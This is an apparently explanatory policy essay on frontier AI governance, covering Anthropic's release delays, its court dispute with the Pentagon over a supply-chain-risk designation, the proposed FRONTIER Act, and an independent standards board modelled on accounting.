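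In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's own 14-day wait absurdly short. If six more generations of models remained before AI escaped the company's control, the waits would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would instead add about 12 to 18 months. That is close to the year or two that Amodei said would help, but the actual gain would be smaller because research would continue during each wait.

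Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei answers that one reckless company can endanger everyone even if all the others behave well, so the law has to bind them all. Both could be right, since Anthropic can wait longer while campaigning for a law. It has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei's essay appeared. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors were alarmed.

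Amodei's critics include people who want more regulation and people who want less. David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. Karpf wants regulation, but thinks we should take Amodei seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. The plan is unlikely to become law soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

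### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell a security decision from a punishment. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut it out of defence work.

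Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that the company filed its request on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

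The two rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because they applied different laws, but they suggest opposite answers to whether a company can in practice refuse certain uses of its technology without the government punishing it. The security argument has some merit, since an army shouldn't depend on software that a supplier could change or switch off during an operation. But nearly every developer can influence its own models, so the argument doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out the one that had asked for restrictions.

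An outside examiner could have helped with the technical question by checking whether Anthropic could alter a model after the military had installed it, and whether rival suppliers could do the same. The designation would look more justified if Anthropic's control was unusual, and more like retaliation if every supplier had the same control. The examiner couldn't have settled the political question of whether a private company should be able to set limits on military use.

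The FRONTIER Act would not have prevented this. It would make the Commerce Secretary's stop order the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could sue over any attempt to do so by other means. This protection is useful and might have covered the Fable order, depending on what danger officials had in mind. But an official who gives a different reason, such as the reliability of a military supplier, could still use other laws.

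### A standards board outside the White House

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) thinks any federal AI agency would be open to political abuse. He writes that since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency exists, and Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases. Gadinis argues that the president could fire the official in charge under either plan.

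He would model AI oversight on accounting instead. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was essentially a club. Then the American securities regulator refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standards board separated from the industry that paid for it. Its members began working full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

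Gadinis thinks AI companies already have the beginnings of such a system in their safety frameworks and internal reviews. They lack a standard written by an independent board, and they lack auditors who check whether each company meets it. A government that enforced this standard would find it harder to invent a rule for one company it disliked.

An obvious objection is that nobody elected the board. Its standards might determine how much danger the public has to accept, whereas accounting standards cover how a company reports its profits. If the board judged that risk badly, voters couldn't remove it. They can remove a president, and Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had used the midterm elections to show they were "unhappy about AI". Elected legislators could meet much of the objection by setting the acceptable level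 of risk and leaving the board to design the tests, but they have so far avoided giving a number.

The accounting history also supports government involvement more than Gadinis suggests. The board became independent because a regulator demanded it, and companies follow its standards because governments require them to. Becoming independent also took 28 years, far longer than anyone in this debate expects to have for AI. If Gadinis is right about the Slaughter decision, the American regulator that helps approve board members now answers to the White House too. But it shares that approval power with regulators from other countries, so a purely American board would be more exposed to White House pressure.

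### Protecting an examiner from both sides

The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry, but not on whether they are independent of the government, which would license them.

A fixed term helps against both. An examiner appointed for three years can criticise a company or contradict an official without losing the job the next month. After the Slaughter decision, a term written into the law of a federal agency may offer little protection, so the examiner would be safer in a private body whose contract neither side can end early without proving misconduct. The FRONTIER Act doesn't say how long a verifier's licence lasts, and some of its grounds for revoking one, such as obsolete methods, are open to argument. An official who disliked a report could try to use one of them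 to revoke the licence. The drawback of a fixed term is that it also protects incompetent examiners.

Funding from several sources also helps, if none of them dominates. If five funders each pay a fifth, losing one costs the examiner 20 percent of its budget. If the government pays 80 percent and four foundations share the rest, the examiner still depends on the government. The funders should also have different interests. Six developers might all object to the same test, so funding from all six could protect the examiner little more than funding from one.

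Published reasons make it harder for officials to act on a pretext or to do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to publish final stop orders, with redactions. Provisional orders would go to Congress within three days but wouldn't have to be public. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to answer a verifier that reports an imminent catastrophe. State attorneys general could ask to receive these warnings, but they couldn't issue a stop order. A simple addition would require the Secretary to explain in writing, within a few days, why the government had or hadn't acted. If officials stopped a model that the verifier considered safe, or ignored one it considered dangerous, Congress and the courts would at least know about the disagreement.

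Courts are slower than officials and know less about AI, but judges are harder to fire. A compromise between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft could let the Secretary act at once and have a judge review the order within a week. In the earlier example, a mistaken order would waste $20 million a day for seven days, or $140 million, instead of $900 million. To justify acting first, officials would need to be only about 3 percent sure of a $100 billion danger, instead of 15 percent. The judge would need technical evidence from someone other than the two parties, which an examiner already working inside the company could supply within that week.
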